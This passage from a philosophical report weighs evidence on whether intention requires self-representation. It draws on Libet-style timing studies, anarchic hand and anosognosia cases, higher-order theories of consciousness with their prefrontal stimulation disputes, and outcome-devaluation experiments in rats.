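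The experiment in *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex* (2025) separated intention from action more directly, although it had only one participant, who was not a healthy volunteer. A brain-machine interface detected activity in the participant's motor cortex and stimulated the muscles to close the hand, which produced a tone. When the researchers instead closed the hand at arbitrary times, the participant judged that the movement happened about 170 milliseconds later than when it followed an intention. When they let the intention occur but prevented the movement, the participant judged that the intention happened about 200 milliseconds earlier. The reported time of the tone didn't change in either case.

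Predictability can't easily explain why an intention seems to occur at a different time when no movement follows. But the result also creates a problem for Libet's method. If the reported time of an intention depends partly on what happens next, it doesn't simply reflect when the intention became conscious.

### Reporting an intention or helping to form it

These findings suggest that self-representation only reports on intentions that form without it. People would then resemble Device D, the thermostat whose display has no effect on its heater. This fits the volunteers who corrected their lines without knowing it and the participants who explained choices they hadn't made.

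It goes beyond the evidence in two ways. First, most of these experiments test what people can say, and Pereira and colleagues show that information can affect people's confidence without their reporting it. Second, an inaccurate representation can still have effects, as when a hiker gets lost because she is following a wrong map. Researchers can use choice blindness to check for such effects by changing what people believe they chose and then letting them choose again. People are known to like an option more after selecting it. If merely *believing* they had selected it had the same effect, their representation of their earlier choice would be shaping later ones.

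On the other reading, the experiments measure brief movements but not the plans behind them. *Action fluency and conscious intention* (2026) describes a definition of volition in which the agent is conscious of the action, and the action is spontaneous, has no immediate external trigger, and serves a goal or responds to reasons. Most brain studies concentrate on one of these features. Libet's students had no reason to flex a wrist at one moment rather than another, so the experiment reveals little about how people act on reasons.

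As *The performance of mind* (2026) points out, the students had also consciously decided to move a finger before the recordings began, and only their awareness of the exact moment came late. Wegner and Wheatley mention a similar possibility, citing the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer's proposal that when someone decides in advance to go when the light turns green, the green light may later set off the action without conscious thought. A student who agrees to move when the urge comes has made much the same kind of plan, and wouldn't have moved without it, though the movement may feel unplanned.

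Some plans depend on thinking about oneself. A father who knows that he snaps at his children when he is hungry might put a sandwich in the car before collecting them from school. He makes this plan because he represents his own future hunger and how he is likely to behave when it comes. *Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain* defends free will along these lines, appealing to second-order desires and to the way people shape themselves over time. Measuring half a second of brain activity before a wrist movement can't rule out that such thinking affects what people do.

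This is a good reason to reject the view that self-representation is a mere display, but it doesn't establish the necessity claim. The father has to think about his own states because they are the problem he is trying to solve. Someone who buys milk because the fridge is empty may need to think only about the milk, the fridge and the shop. Libet's students had to understand what they would be doing, but on Bratman's theory they could plan a future movement without representing their intention to make it. An experiment testing whether planning in general depends on self-representation would have to remove people's ability to represent their own goals while leaving the rest of their planning intact, and none of these procedures does that.

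## Patients in whom purposeful action and self-awareness separate

Researchers cannot ethically remove a volunteer's ability to represent her own goals to test whether she can still plan. Strokes and other brain damage occasionally provide similar evidence, because they can destroy one ability and spare others that normally go with it.

### What a single patient can prove

Neuropsychologists look for pairs of patients with opposite problems. As *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* explains, damage to one part of the brain (Broca's area) impairs the production of speech, and damage to another (Wernicke's area) impairs its comprehension. If one patient scores 30 out of 100 for speaking and 90 for understanding, speaking might just be harder, so that losing some general language ability affects it first. But if a second patient scores 80 for speaking and 40 for understanding,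 the scores must depend on at least two things. If they depended on a single ability, she would need both more of it than the first patient, to speak better, and less of it, to understand worse.

This pattern is called a double dissociation, and *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* proves a general version of the argument. *Systemic neuropsychology* notes that damage to a single distributed network can produce the same pattern, so the pattern doesn't prove that the brain has a separate part for each ability.

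A single patient who had an intention without representing any of her goal-directed states would refute the necessity claim, and one who represented such a state but had no intention would refute the sufficiency claim. But we can't infer from one patient how common a pattern is, particularly if doctors tend to write up their strangest cases. Group averages, meanwhile, can misrepresent individual patients. The two patients described above have average scores of 55 for speaking and 65 for understanding, which suggests moderate trouble with both, but neither patient fits that description.

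### Mrs GP's left hand

In *The anarchic hand*, Della Sala (2005) describes a dinner he and his colleagues had with a patient, Mrs GP, and her family. To her dismay, her left hand picked up some leftover fish bones and put them in her mouth. A little later, while she was begging it not to embarrass her again, it grabbed the ice cream her brother was licking. Her right hand intervened, and the ice cream fell on the floor in the struggle. Mrs GP apologised and said that the hand had a mind of its own.

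People with an anarchic hand know that the hand is theirs, but say they don't intend what it does and can't stop it. The movements can be goal-directed in the sense used in this report. Mylopoulos quotes an account of another patient, JC, who was turning the pages of a magazine with his left hand when an examiner touched his right fingers with a pen. The right hand reached for the pen and followed it as the examiner moved it away, until the arm was a foot above the table. JC didn't know that his arm was moving.

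Della Sala and his colleagues reviewed 39 detailed cases. Most of the patients had damage near the middle of the frontal lobe opposite the affected hand, centred on the supplementary motor area, which helps to start movements without an outside prompt. Della Sala suggests that this damage leaves the hand under the control of a neighbouring system that responds to objects in view. But *Anarchy in the brain* (Pacella, Bertagnoli and colleagues, 2024) compared three patients and found that they shared damage to connections between brain areas, while no area of grey matter was damaged in all three. The condition is too rare for large group studies, so the cause may stay uncertain for some time.

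### Whose intention was it?

Pacella and colleagues describe the condition as a lack of awareness of motor intention. When the intention to move arises, patients aren't aware that they are the source of the movement. If this is right, and a motor intention is an intention in the ordinary sense, Mrs GP intended to take the ice cream without being aware of it. She might still have represented the intention unconsciously, but the case would at least give some reason to doubt the necessity claim. Rigato (2019) instead classes the movements of an anarchic hand as "sub-actional", meaning that they aren't the patient's actions. People who hold the necessity claim can likewise reply that the grasp has a purpose but the patient didn't intend it.

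If the only reason for this reply were that Mrs GP doesn't recognise the grasp as her own doing, it would build self-representation into the meaning of "intention", and no patient's case could refute the claim that intention requires it. But there are independent reasons for the reply. Mrs GP wanted to get through dinner without embarrassment, and an intention to grab her brother's ice cream would normally have had to give way to that plan. She also couldn't reconsider the grasp or call it off. Bratman's planning theory, which doesn't require people to represent their intentions, therefore implies the same conclusion as Rigato's.

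I think the reply is right about Mrs GP, so her case doesn't refute the necessity claim. It doesn't support the claim either, because the grasp lacked both the usual self-awareness and any connection with her plans, and either lack could explain why it wasn't intentional.

Patients with utilisation behaviour feel compelled to use objects they see. During a test, one of Della Sala's patients noticed an apple and a knife, peeled the apple and ate it. He had just finished a meal and knew that the apple wasn't his. When the examiner asked why he was eating it, he said, "Because it is here." An object within reach had prompted his behaviour, as one had prompted Mrs GP's, but he never disowned what he did. Many people would say that he ate the apple on purpose but that she didn't take the ice cream on purpose. This might suggest that recognising an action as one's own makes it intentional.

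But Pacherie argues that people with utilisation behaviour have lost the ability to form intentions of their own, whereas people with an anarchic hand still form them but can't make the hand carry them out. The man with the apple may have accepted his behaviour because he had no plan for it to conflict with. If Pacherie is right, his case is also a problem for the sufficiency claim, because he knew what he was doing but lacked an intention of the usual kind.

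Mrs GP's case raises a similar problem for the sufficiency claim. She could see the hand going for the ice cream, knew it was hers, and described it as doing whatever it pleased. So she seems to have represented a goal-directed state of her own without intending to take the ice cream. A defender could answer that she knew about this state only by watching, as a bystander would, or that knowing about it gave her no control over it. Both answers are reasonable, but each adds a condition to the claim, as its defenders also had to do for the thermostats.

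### Movements that seem to be someone else's

People with delusions of control, which can occur in schizophrenia, go further than Mrs GP and attribute their movements to another agent. Mylopoulos quotes one patient who complained, "My grandfather hypnotized me and now he moves my foot up and down."

A popular explanation is that these patients predict the effects of their own movements badly, so what they feel seems to come from outside. Researchers have tested prediction in schizophrenia with a force-matching task, which *Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions* describes. A participant feels a force and then tries to reproduce it by pressing on herself, either directly or through a robot. If the original force is 2 newtons and her own touch feels a third weaker than the same touch from outside, she will have to press directly with 3 newtons for the two forces to feel equal.

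Healthy people press too hard on themselves and are more accurate with the robot. According to *Schizophrenia and disordered sensorimotor control*, this difference is smaller in patients with schizophrenia, so they match the force more accurately than healthy people when they press on themselves. Inattention or poor motivation can't easily explain this, because either should make people less accurate.

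Poor prediction can't fully explain the delusion. *Predictions of bimanual self-touch* reports that people with schizotypal traits, which researchers treat as a mild analogue of schizophrenia, also dampen the sensation of their own touch less than usual, but presumably most of them don't believe that someone else is controlling their movements. Poor prediction also doesn't explain the anarchic hand, which reaches and grasps accurately. Blakemore, Wolpert and Frith (2002), in *Abnormalities in the awareness of action*, trace both conditions to the system that controls movement, but suggest that damage to different components of it causes different symptoms.

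We can't tell from the complaint about the grandfather whether the man had any reason to move his foot, so it's unclear whether that disowned movement was intentional. A clearer case would be a man who wants to look tidy for a visitor and combs his hair, but feels that somebody else is moving his arm. His movements carry out his plan, so we have a reason to call them intentional, which we lacked for Mrs GP. He can still represent his goal of looking tidy, so the case doesn't refute the necessity claim. But he doesn't recognise himself as combing his hair. If some patients are like this, intentional action doesn't require a system to recognise itself as doing what it does, contrary to part of the original proposal.

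### Posting a card through a slot

The patient D.F. can post a letter through a slot whose angle she can't report, but she doesn't doubt that she is the one acting. Carbon monoxide poisoning in 1988 damaged areas on both sides of her brain that are involved in recognising shapes. According to *How do the two visual streams interact with each other?*, video recordings showed her hand starting to rotate the right way as soon as it started moving towards the slot.

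In a later experiment, she also couldn't turn a plaque in her hand to match the slot while keeping her arm still, so her difficulty wasn't only with finding words. Like blindsight, her case suggests that vision can guide a person's movements without the person being aware of what they see.

People with optic ataxia, which usually follows damage to the parietal lobe, appear to have the reverse problem, in that they can describe objects but have great trouble reaching for them. Together with D.F., they seem to provide a double dissociation between seeing to recognise and seeing to act. Hesse and Schenk (2013), in *Grasping and Pointing in Visual Periphery*, question this because D.F. also reaches poorly for things at the edge of her vision. Thomas Schenk offers another reading, which *Sharing the World* summarises, that D.F. may have kept information about where things are relative to her hand,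 whether she uses it to act or to perceive. In a perceptual task, she was good at judging which of two dots was nearer to her finger but bad at judging which was nearer to a cross.

It doesn't matter for the necessity claim which reading is correct. D.F. intends to post the card and knows that she does. She can't report the angle of the slot, but that is a fact about the world, not her mind. Like the man who saws Smith's plank without knowing whose it is, she acts intentionally under one description (posting a card), even if not under another (turning her wrist to 45 degrees). Her case would threaten the claim only if she posted the card on purpose while having no representation of wanting to post it.

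*Information generation as a functional basis of consciousness* cites an experiment in which D.F. saw the slot, waited a few seconds in the dark and then failed to post the card correctly. Most plans require people to use information after it has gone from view, so we may learn little from her skill at the slot about how people carry them out.

### Raising an arm that doesn't move

Some people with a paralysed arm insist that they have just raised it. One woman, for example, claimed to have lifted both arms. If they were making this up, we could learn nothing about their intentions from their claims.

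Fotopoulou, Tsakiris and colleagues (2008), in *The role of motor intention in motor awareness*, tested eight patients with a paralysed left arm, four of whom denied the paralysis. The researchers used a rubber hand to give the patients false visual evidence about whether the left hand was moving. Each time, they asked the patient to raise the hand, said that an experimenter would raise it, or gave the patient no reason to expect movement. When the rubber hand stayed still, patients who denied their paralysis were more likely to say it had moved if they had been trying to move it themselves. The other four didn't make this mistake. Expecting a movement can't explain the result, since patients also expected one when the experimenter was going to raise the hand.

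Another experiment used patients' movements as evidence instead of their reports. If you draw straight lines with one hand while drawing circles with the other, the lines tend to turn into ovals. Francesca Garbarini and her colleagues asked patients who denied their paralysis to draw lines with the good hand and circles with the paralysed one. The paralysed hand didn't move, but the good hand drew ovals, much as it does in healthy people who move both hands. Patients who accepted that they were paralysed didn't show the effect. As Mylopoulos says, this strongly suggests that patients who deny their paralysis form an intention to move the paralysed arm.

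"Intention" in these studies often means a programme for moving a limb, which is less than meaning to do something. But these patients had understood a request and were trying to comply, so they probably had intentions in the ordinary sense too. They were wrong about the result. Mylopoulos proposes that people automatically come to think they are doing what they intend to do, and give up that thought if they notice nothing is happening. Patients who deny their paralysis may be unable to give it up. In a word-guessing game, nine such patients were about as confident after one clue as healthy people were after four, and they tended to stick to wrong guesses when later clues contradicted them.

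On this account, the patients' awareness of acting depends on a real intention, even though no action follows. They are therefore poor evidence against the sufficiency claim, because a counterexample would have to be a case of self-representation without intention.

### Intentions produced by an electrode

Brain stimulation may separate purposeful action from self-awareness. In 2009, Michel Desmurget and his colleagues published a study of patients who were awake during brain surgery. *The biophysical bases of will-less behaviors* reports that stimulating the parietal lobe made these patients want to move, but they didn't. When the researchers increased the current, the patients said they had moved when they hadn't.

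The evidence from parietal stimulation comes from only four patients, according to *Illusory Sensation of Movement Induced by Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation*, and one of them had a tumour close to the site that might have changed how that part of the brain was organised. The paper's own experiment stimulated volunteers' parietal cortex magnetically, through the skull, and none felt a movement. But it used a slightly different site and half-second bursts, while Desmurget's bursts lasted four seconds.

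The weaker stimulation may have produced an intention, which the patient then became aware of in the normal way, or it may have produced only the awareness, so that she seemed to herself to intend a movement when she didn't. *Free will debates* points out that the study shows where awareness of an intention can arise, not where the intention itself does. It adds that nobody tested whether patients could distinguish the feeling caused by the current from an intention of their own. Some evidence from strokes favours the second interpretation. According to *Impaired awareness of motor intention in functional neurological disorder*, people with damage to this part of the parietal lobe report wanting to move at a time closer to the movement. They still make the movement, so the damage seems to affect their awareness of the intention more than the intention itself.

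Even the second interpretation wouldn't refute the sufficiency claim, because the patient, like the woman who only thought she had intended to phone her sister, would have no goal-directed state to represent. Garbarini's drawing task suggests a way to choose between the interpretations. While the patient drew straight lines with her right hand, a surgeon could stimulate her parietal lobe until she felt that she wanted to draw circles with her left. If the lines turned into ovals, the stimulation probably produced more than the feeling of an intention.

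## Brain experiments that test higher-order theories

To distinguish an intention from awareness of it, researchers need two situations in which the intention is the same but the awareness differs. Experiments on vision have used this approach because higher-order theories make a testable prediction about seeing.

### Equal performance, different awareness

If the higher-order state that makes people aware of seeing can change while their visual state stays the same, they should sometimes do equally well at a visual task in two conditions but be aware of seeing something more often in one than in the other. If consciousness depends only on the strength of the visual state, however, awareness should rise and fall with performance.

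Blindsight, which follows damage to the visual cortex, seems to fit the prediction. Bownds (2006) reports in *Brain correlates of visual consciousness* that some patients identify more than 80 per cent of stimuli correctly while believing they are guessing. Suppose a patient gets 82 out of 100 right in the blind part of her visual field. If researchers dim the stimuli in the healthy part until she gets 82 right there too, she still says she sees something only in the healthy part.

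Rosenthal counts blindsight as support for higher-order theories, which can explain it as a visual state occurring without the higher-order state that would make the patient aware of it. But blindsight results from damage to the visual system, so the patient's visual states may also be abnormal. Some researchers suspect that these patients do see, but only faintly. As *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* explains, a cautious patient with a faint impression may answer "not seen" if the only alternative is "seen". Blindsight seems to disappear when patients can choose from four answers that include "weak experience". A better test would compare two conditions in people whose visual systems are intact.

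### Squares, diamonds and masks

In *Relative blindsight in normal observers*, Lau and Passingham (2006) showed healthy volunteers a square or a diamond, followed by a mask, a figure that fitted around the shape's outline. The volunteers said which shape it was and then whether they had seen it or guessed. A mask makes a shape harder to identify, but as the delay before the mask increases, accuracy first falls and then rises, so a short delay and a longer one can produce the same accuracy.

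The volunteers were almost equally accurate whether the mask came 33 or 100 milliseconds after the shape, but at the shorter delay they were more likely to say they had guessed. Lau and Passingham compared brain activity at the two delays and found a difference in only one area, the middle of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper side of the frontal lobe. This area was more active at the longer delay, when people more often reported seeing the shape. When they compared correct with incorrect answers, they found differences across much of the brain, including parietal areas that earlier studies had linked to consciousness. Those studies may have measured differences in performance rather than in consciousness, because people usually perform better when they see more.

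Higher-order theories predict this pattern, but it depends on performance really being equal. Balsdon and Azzopardi repeated the experiment in *Absolute and relative blindsight* and found that the difference in awareness disappeared when they measured performance in a way that response bias couldn't affect. The made-up results below show how bias can mislead.

| Condition | Diamonds called "diamond" | Squares called "diamond" | Correct answers | *d*′ |
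|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 75 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 75% | 1.35 |
| Bias towards "diamond" | 95 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 75% | 1.77 |

The percentages are the same, but *d*′ is higher in the biased condition, which means people told the shapes apart better. If they also reported seeing more in that condition, their better vision could explain it.

Even with *d*′ matched, the shapes might look different in ways the task doesn't measure. A diamond could look brighter at the longer delay without being easier to tell from a square. A defender of first-order theories could then explain the reports through the visual states alone. Lau and Passingham's scans count against a simple version of this explanation because they showed no corresponding difference in visual areas. However, scans can miss small differences.

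Researchers have also found it difficult to produce anything like full blindsight in healthy people. *Human observers have optimal introspective access to perceptual processes* reports no sign that people could perform the task without awareness, even with masked stimuli. This suggests that performance and awareness are hard to separate in an undamaged brain, though it doesn't rule out a smaller difference in awareness at equal performance.

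### Disrupting the prefrontal cortex

A brain area can be more active during conscious seeing without helping to produce it. In 2010, Rounis, Lau and colleagues tested what happens when the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex works less well. They used theta-burst stimulation, a rapid series of magnetic pulses through the skull that is thought to make the cortex beneath less active for up to 20 minutes. Twenty volunteers received 20 seconds of pulses on each side of the head and, for comparison, a sham treatment.

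On each trial, a square and a diamond appeared side by side, followed by a mask. The volunteers said which shape was on which side and whether the display had looked clear or unclear. The experimenters kept accuracy near 75 per cent by adjusting the contrast. They subtracted *d*′ from meta-*d*′, which Pereira and colleagues also used to measure how well people judge their own answers. For example, if *d*′ is 1.35 and meta-*d*′ falls from 1.25 to 0.85, the difference falls from −0.10 to −0.50. Rounis's team reported that the difference was about 0.4 lower after real stimulation than after sham stimulation, although accuracy stayed the same.

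Bor, Schwartzman and colleagues (2017) could not reproduce this in *Theta-burst transcranial magnetic stimulation to the prefrontal or parietal cortex*. They replaced the sham with real pulses to the top of the head. Prefrontal stimulation often makes the face twitch and can hurt a little, so the original volunteers could probably tell it from the sham, which might have influenced their ratings. Bor's team also asked volunteers to rate confidence instead of clarity. In their first experiment, the score changed by almost the same amount in the prefrontal and control groups, and the difference of 0.06 was in the opposite direction to the original effect.

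In a second experiment, each volunteer first received prefrontal stimulation, and those who showed a large effect returned for the control treatment. Of the 17 volunteers with usable results, three got worse at judging their own answers after prefrontal stimulation and four got better. No volunteer both got worse after prefrontal stimulation and stayed the same after the control treatment.

Researchers have since argued about which volunteers' results to count. Bor's team excluded anyone who gave a particular answer less than 5 per cent or more than 95 per cent of the time on certain kinds of trial, because *d*′ and meta-*d*′ become unreliable at those extremes. Both measures convert percentages to a scale on which the same change counts for more near 0 or 100 per cent. A rise from 50 to 54 per cent adds 0.10 on that scale, while a rise from 95 to 99 per cent adds 0.68, so a few stray answers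 near the extremes can change a score a lot. The rule removed 27 of 90 volunteers in the team's first experiment and would have removed 13 of the 20 in the original study.

Ruby, Maniscalco and Peters (2018), in *On a 'failed' attempt to manipulate visual metacognition with transcranial magnetic stimulation*, object that the exclusions were unnecessary and made a real effect harder to find. In their computer simulations, keeping the excluded volunteers in didn't produce more false positives. They also point out that the first experiment seemed to agree with the original study until Bor's team removed these volunteers.

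In *Response to Ruby et al*, Bor, Barrett and colleagues (2018) say that they excluded the scores because those scores no longer measured metacognition, whatever their effect on false positives. They add that the apparent agreement came mostly from an improvement in the control group, and that it disappeared when they used a more suitable statistical test or other ways of estimating meta-*d*′.

Bor's team have the stronger argument, since a procedure can have an acceptable false-positive rate and still use scores that mean little. But under their rule, the original study would have only seven usable volunteers, too few to show that stimulation has no effect. In their own first experiment, the prefrontal and control groups had just 12 volunteers each after exclusions. They accept that the role of the prefrontal cortex is still an open question. Another experiment, *Perceptual metacognition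 of human faces*, compared stimulation of the lateral prefrontal cortex with stimulation of an area that processes touch, and concluded that the prefrontal area supports people's ability to judge their own answers about faces.

Even a clear result would be weaker evidence for or against higher-order theories than it seems. Rosenthal distinguishes metacognition, the ability to monitor and assess what one knows, from the awareness that makes a state conscious. A woman could be fully aware of seeing a diamond and still judge poorly how often she is right. If this distinction holds, stimulation might impair her metacognition without affecting her awareness, or the reverse.

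### Does awareness depend on the prefrontal cortex?

Permanent damage to the prefrontal cortex should have a larger effect than a few seconds of magnetic pulses. If every conscious experience needs a higher-order state there, people who lose much of this area should have something like blindsight for everything they look at. According to Bor and colleagues, studies of such patients have given mixed results and tend to show, at most, slight difficulty in consciously detecting things. They also mention a study of seven patients in which damage near the front of the prefrontal cortex impaired the patients' ability to judge their own perceptions but not their own memories.

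One possible answer is that other areas take over after the damage. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because nearly any patient who sees normally could have recovered this way. Temporary stimulation avoids this problem because it leaves the brain no time to reorganise, so the disputed experiment by Rounis's team has been especially important. Defenders of the theory can also point out that damage rarely destroys the whole prefrontal cortex on both sides.

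A simpler answer is that higher-order theories don't have to place these states in the prefrontal cortex. They require one state to represent another, but don't specify where in the brain this happens. Rosenthal thinks higher-order awareness "almost certainly" occurs in the prefrontal cortex, but the psychologist Axel Cleeremans, who also defends a higher-order theory, says that "nobody is certain". On Kriegel's theory, the awareness is part of the conscious state itself, so it could presumably occur in visual areas.

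This answer protects the theories from the evidence about prefrontal damage, but if higher-order states could be anywhere, then finding more prefrontal activity when people report seeing a shape no longer supports the theories much either.

Prefrontal activity might also have more to do with reporting than with seeing. When each eye receives a different image, people see one image for a while and then the other. Bor and colleagues describe an experiment that detected these switches from reflexive eye movements, without asking people to report them. Prefrontal activity was much weaker than when people reported the switches. However, *The involvement of the human prefrontal cortex* used electrodes inside the skull and found prefrontal activity related to awareness beginning about 200 to 300 milliseconds after a faint stimulus appeared. Activity this early is less likely to come only from preparing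 an answer, though it could still be a consequence of seeing rather than a cause.

### What the prefrontal cortex represents

The Cogitate consortium ran a large experiment to investigate which details of a conscious experience could be found in the prefrontal cortex. In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) report the results for two theories, neither of which is higher-order. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that a state becomes conscious when a network that includes the prefrontal cortex broadcasts it widely through the brain. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with the way a network affects itself, and its supporters expect to find the relevant network mainly at the back of the brain. Supporters of both theories agreed in advance which results would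 count against each theory.

The 256 participants looked at clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Researchers recorded brain activity with scanners, with magnetic sensors outside the head or, in patients awaiting treatment for epilepsy, with electrodes inside the skull. They then trained computer programs to work out from this activity what a person was looking at.

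The programs could tell faces from objects more than 95 per cent of the time using data from electrodes at the back of the brain. Using data from prefrontal electrodes, they were right about 70 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50, and only for a few tenths of a second, even when the picture stayed on the screen for much longer. The direction a face was turned was easy to read from activity at the back of the brain, but the programs could not detect it in prefrontal data from electrodes or scanners. With prefrontal data from magnetic sensors, they were right 35 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 33, and the difference may have come from signals leaking in from elsewhere. The researchers found no prefrontal information about which particular face or object a person was seeing.

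The workspace theory also predicts a burst of prefrontal activity when a picture disappears, because the person's experience has changed. In the main analysis, many of the 655 prefrontal electrodes responded when a picture appeared, but none showed the predicted response to both its appearance and its disappearance.

Ferrante and colleagues explain that the findings about content also challenge higher-order theories on which the prefrontal cortex *supplies* the content of visual experience, such as the one that Richard Brown, Hakwan Lau and Joseph LeDoux published in 2019. On such a theory, when a woman consciously sees a face turned to the left, a prefrontal state should represent the face as turned to the left. The findings don't challenge theories on which the prefrontal cortex only *enables* her to be conscious of content in visual areas. Ferrante and colleagues give versions published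 in 2020 by Cleeremans and by the neuroscientist Stephen Fleming as examples. The findings about timing are mainly a problem for the workspace theory.

Rosenthal's theory also seems to face this challenge, since he thinks that higher-order thoughts determine how things seem and that they almost certainly occur in the prefrontal cortex. He could reply that the prefrontal cortex represents the direction of the face in a pattern too fine for these methods to detect. This is possible, because the study didn't record from single neurons. But the methods did detect the difference between faces and objects, so he would need to explain why one part of the thought is so much harder to find than another. The study also didn't compare seeing with not seeing, because participants saw every picture clearly.

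### Rich and sparse higher-order states

ETHOS, a project led by Fleming and Cleeremans that began in 2024, has as one of its main subjects the difference between supplying content and enabling awareness of it. The Templeton World Charity Foundation, in *How ETHOS* (2025), describes the project's aim as testing higher-order theories against each other. On a "rich" theory, the higher-order state that makes someone aware of seeing an apple repeats details such as that the apple is red and round. On a "sparse" theory, those details stay in the visual system, and the higher-order state only points to the visual state and marks it as strong or reliable.

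The project also asks whether higher-order states can misrepresent visual ones, as Rosenthal and Brown allow.

The foundation describes three planned experiments, which other researchers would carry out so that Fleming and Cleeremans couldn't influence the results. The first, led by Rachel Denison and Megan Peters, uses adaptation to distinguish rich theories from sparse ones. After staring at lines that tilt to the left, for example, people tend to see upright lines as tilting to the right. If higher-order states contain details of their own, researchers might be able to adapt them separately from visual states.

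Nadine Dijkstra and Jorge Morales planned to use brain imaging to compare perception with imagination. Seeing an apple and picturing one can involve similar visual activity, and on some sparse theories a higher-order state marks the difference. In the remaining experiment, led by Zoltan Dienes, a hypnotised person would receive the suggestion that a red apple is green. Fleming says that a change in the higher-order representation would support rich theories that allow misrepresentation. But the suggestion might also change the visual state, in which case nothing would be misrepresented, or it might change only what the person says. The most informative result would be clear evidence that the person's visual system still represented red while they really experienced green.

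In March 2025, the teams were still doing pilot work and aimed to finish the designs by July. The foundation also funds a separate project, described in *Testing predictions of first order and higher order theories of consciousness*. Its researchers use change blindness to test whether conscious experience can occur without the prefrontal activity that higher-order theorists expect.

Whether higher-order states are rich or sparse matters for intention too. If they are sparse, being aware of wanting tea might take little more than a marker indicating that the goal of drinking it is active and not just imagined. Such a marker is much simpler than a thought about oneself as someone who wants tea, and closer to the single memory cell in Device B, the thermostat that records whether it is heating. Unlike in Device B, though, other parts of the brain would have to use the marker.

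### A matched test for intention

All these experiments concern vision. The experimenter knows whether the screen showed a square or a diamond and can check the volunteer's answer against it. When people form their own intentions, as Libet's students did when they chose a moment to move, the experimenter has nothing external to check their reports against. A test for intention would therefore have to assign people goals and then vary how aware they were of those goals.

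An experiment could do this by adapting the masked shapes. A square would be the cue to move a cursor to a red box, and a diamond the cue to move it to a blue one. After the mask, a maze would appear with two gates, only one of which led to the correct box. The layout would change on every trial, so the participant couldn't succeed by learning one movement for each shape. Once she had moved through a gate, the screen would go blank, and she would say which box she had been heading for and whether she had known this or was guessing.

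The researchers would look for two delays between shape and mask at which she chose the right gate equally often but was aware of her goal more often at one than at the other. For example, she might choose correctly on 75 of 100 trials at both delays, but report knowing her goal on 70 trials at one delay and 45 at the other. They would have to measure her choices in a way that bias couldn't distort, as Balsdon and Azzopardi did for vision.

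She might also work out her goal by noticing which gate she had chosen, so the researchers could sometimes ask her before she moved. She might also be more aware of her goal simply because she had seen the shape more clearly. The researchers could also ask about the shape and compare only trials on which she said she hadn't seen it, provided her choices were still equally good on those trials.

If the difference in awareness remained after these checks, it would show that people can pursue a goal equally well with less awareness of it. We would also have some reason to call the goal an intention, because the participant would have worked out how to reach it, which on Bratman's theory is part of what people do with intentions. But she would know throughout that she was trying to follow the shapes, so the result would apply only to the more specific goal of reaching the red or the blue box.

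She might say "I guessed" even if she had represented that specific goal. Pereira and colleagues found that people's confidence can reflect errors they don't report, so the researchers could ask her to bet on whether she was heading for the right box. If, on the trials where she said she was guessing, she chose the right gate well above chance but bet no more on her correct choices than on her mistakes, that would be real evidence against the necessity claim. A defender of the claim could say that she represented her goal in some way that affected neither her answers nor her bets, but would then have to explain what that representation did.

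## Goal-directed action and self-knowledge in animals and infants

A rat can't tell an experimenter which box it was heading for or whether it was guessing, so psychologists have to infer its goals from its behavior. Their best test for goals doesn't require the rat to know anything about itself.

### Spoiling the food

The test for goal-directed action is called outcome devaluation. In an early version, reported in Adams and Dickinson's *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. Some then ate the pellets away from the lever and fell ill from an injection of lithium chloride. A comparison group received the pellets and injections at separate times. When the rats got the lever back, those that had fallen ill after eating the pellets pressed it less than the comparison group did.

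The lever produced no food in this final test. If pellets had still arrived, the rats could have learned to stop pressing because each press brought something nasty. Without them, a rat had to combine what it had learned at the lever with what it had learned elsewhere. One way to do so is to calculate

value of pressing = chance that a press brings a pellet × current value of a pellet

Suppose a lever press has a 0.5 chance of producing a pellet worth 8 to a rat, so that pressing is worth 4. If illness lowers the pellet's value to −2, pressing is worth −1, and a goal-directed rat should stop before it has earned a single bad pellet. If pressing is a habit, the sight of the lever triggers it, so devaluing the pellets somewhere else makes no difference. Rats form habits like this with enough practice. Adams compared rats that had made 100 rewarded presses with rats that had made 500, and only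 those with less training pressed less after the food was devalued.

*Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026) used fullness instead of illness. Mice that had pressed a lever to earn one flavour of liquid food drank that flavour for 45 minutes before one test and a different flavour before another. Mice with limited training pressed less after drinking the flavour they had worked for. They had drunk similar amounts both times, so general fullness can't explain the difference.

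Putting an animal off a reward does not always reduce every action that leads to it. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for a sugar solution. To put eight of the rats off the sugar, they injected them with lithium chloride straight after their one session with it. The other eight received the injection six hours later, too late to have that effect. In a test without sugar the next day, the rats injected straight away performed the second action less than the others but the first just as often.

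In another experiment, all the rats received the injection straight after the session, and half of them then tasted the sugar again. Tasting it again reduced the earlier action but not the later one. Balleine and colleagues conclude that simple conditioning influences the action closest to the reward, whereas the earlier action depends on the sugar's value as the rat has experienced it, so the rat has to taste the sugar again to discover that it no longer likes it.

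The rat may learn only that the sugar is nasty, and nothing about its own desires. Similarly, someone who was once ill after eating oysters may refuse them the next time without thinking about what she wants.

A thermostat can seem to pass the devaluation test too. If you turn its dial down from 20 degrees to 15, it stops heating a room at 18 without any new learning. But the dial acts on the switch directly, and nothing in the device represents what the switch does. If somebody connected the switch to a cooler, the thermostat would keep cooling a cold room. The rat has learned what its action brings about, and this knowledge can be specific. In experiments by Robert Rescorla, rats earned one food by pressing a lever and another by pulling a chain. After one of the foods had made them ill, they were less likely to perform the action that had earned it.

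So we can distinguish the rat from an ordinary thermostat without mentioning self-representation. The rat's action depends on its representations of an outcome and of that outcome's current value, both of which are first-order. Psychologists call behaviour "goal-directed" only when it has this structure, which a thermostat's behaviour lacks. But someone could build a device that learned which of its switches warmed the room and chose between them in the same way. Anyone who thinks such a device would intend nothing must therefore hold that intention requires more than goal-directed behaviour in this sense.

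### Monkeys that decline a test

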